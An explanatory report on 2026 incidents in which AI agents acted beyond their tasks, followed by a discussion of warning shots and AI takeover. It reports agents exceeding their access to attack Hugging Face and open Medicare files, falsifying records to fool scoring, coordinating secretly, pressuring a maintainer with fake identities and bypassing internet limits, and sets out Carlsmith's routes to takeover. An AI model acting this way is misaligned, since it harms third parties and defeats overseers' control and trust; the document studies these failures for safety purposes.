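The agents falsified records to fool the automated scoring system. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Agents hiding from people might have written fewer messages and put more effort into falsifying their records, so a secret plan may not leave as complete a record as this one.

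OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The account of the May and June warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the law should require companies to give investigators access after serious incidents.

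### Two other incidents

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

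In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff terminated all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no system designed to watch these tests as they ran, so the agents could have been acting outside their task for up to three days before anyone at AISI knew.

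The third incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By August, OpenAI was reviewing the records of millions of past runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and that may be how it found out.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the organisation running them connected them to it | Time from act to discovery | Next step |
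|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | AISI stopped all runs within about an hour |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about eleven and a half hours to get from their first piece of internal data to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Of the responses in the table, only AISI's reaction after its alert was faster. To stop the attack in time, OpenAI would have had to act on one of the earlier warnings.

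Such delays would matter less against a plan with slow physical steps. If each trial took 14 weeks, as in the fastest chip production, even an 84-day delay would be shorter than one trial. But someone would still have to recognise what the evidence meant, and OpenAI had seen signs of the message board more than six weeks before the attack.

These three incidents were also all eventually discovered. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, and any incident still undiscovered has a longer detection delay than comparable incidents in the table.

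### Whether early failures would warn people

Defenders can also learn by trial and error, provided that failed attacks come before any successful one. Writers on AI risk call an early failed attack a warning shot. titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that warning shots are likely because the worst-judged attacks will come first. An AI that plans to overpower humanity must estimate how long to prepare. If many AIs are doing this, the first to attack will be the one that most underestimates the time required.

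titotal illustrates the argument with 1,000 AIs that each need ten years. Their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. In the simulations the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, far too early to succeed. With only ten AIs, it came after about 7.5 years. Since each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that nobody attacks early is 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* AIs, which is 1 in 8 for three AIs and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

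The result depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. If they shared most of their error, the total spread could still be two years while individual estimates differed from the group's average by a standard deviation of only half a year. The first of 1,000 attacks would then come about 1.6 years before the group's average estimate, instead of 6.5. About one time in five, even the first attack would come late enough to be fully prepared. This matters because AIs may well be copies of one another, as about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were.

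titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI goes very quickly from harmless to unstoppable. It also fails in a version of the model where early AIs expect to need about a century, because much better ones arrive before they act. A clumsy first attack might make people complacent, but titotal expects a series of increasingly serious ones to produce overwhelming support for strict safety measures or a ban.

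Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less from warnings. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page of the online supplement to their book, gives several reasons. Early signs tend to be ambiguous because an AI may misbehave only occasionally or in an artificial test. People also get used to each sign before the next arrives. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would involve a weaker system. AI companies could then argue that the solution is a smarter AI, or better control over who uses it.

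They also doubt that a shock by itself leads to a sensible response. COVID-19 drew worldwide attention to pandemics, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without new restrictions. By contrast, NASA learned a lot from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes.

### Joe Carlsmith on first critical tries

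The dispute about warnings is part of a larger one about Yudkowsky's claim that humans must get the design of a superintelligence right on the first critical try. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the phrase can describe almost anything. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try that relies on the assumption that nobody has poisoned it, but this is no cause for worry because the assumption is very probably true.

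Carlsmith also notes that people can learn from any failure that leaves them able to try again, including catching an AI in an unsuccessful attempt to take over. Complex projects sometimes work the first time, as the moon landing did, because their builders had learned enough under similar conditions with less at stake. It is hard to know whether a weaker AI, or one that cannot yet take over, behaves enough like one that can for those lessons to apply. It might not if the AI behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. One commenter adds that people may not make the effort to learn from safer systems, even where they could learn enough.

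For Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they would succeed if they tried to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- One AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it by coordinating.
- Many AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Many AIs could do it without coordinating over a long period, though people would then have more time to notice and correct each case.

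He thinks people may be able to prevent the first situation altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. The second is harder to prevent, because restraining one powerful AI may require help from other AIs, which could then join it. He suggests denying AIs the means to coordinate as one defence.

The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging test of that defence. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they communicated for two months before the attack, and most of those on the board joined in once it began. Carlsmith also describes AIs joining a rebellion after seeing another AI start one. The agents in July did something outwardly similar, but they were trying to pass a test and were nowhere near able to disempower anybody, so people could learn from the failure.

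### The response in 2026

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after announcing its agents' part in the attack.

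On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run. The company then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Development continued, and by December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

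These pauses were costly enough to count against the supplement's description of humanity's usual response as "a collective shrug". They also followed failures that caused little lasting harm, which fits titotal's expectation that people would react long before a global catastrophe. But the pauses were temporary and mostly OpenAI's own decisions, much weaker than the strict measures or ban that titotal predicted would follow repeated attacks. The second loss of control, two months after the first, suggests that the July corrections did not fix the whole problem.

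Official action is harder to interpret. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in direct response to the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was also investigating several AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. But Axios reported that this investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

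OpenAI's investigation was more thorough than the supplement suggests, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies retrain a misbehaving model instead of working out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI published 37 pages on the incident and let outsiders publish another 91. Those reports trace the attack closely, but the outside researchers' brief did not cover how training had produced a model that would behave this way. METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests retraining models without particular parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
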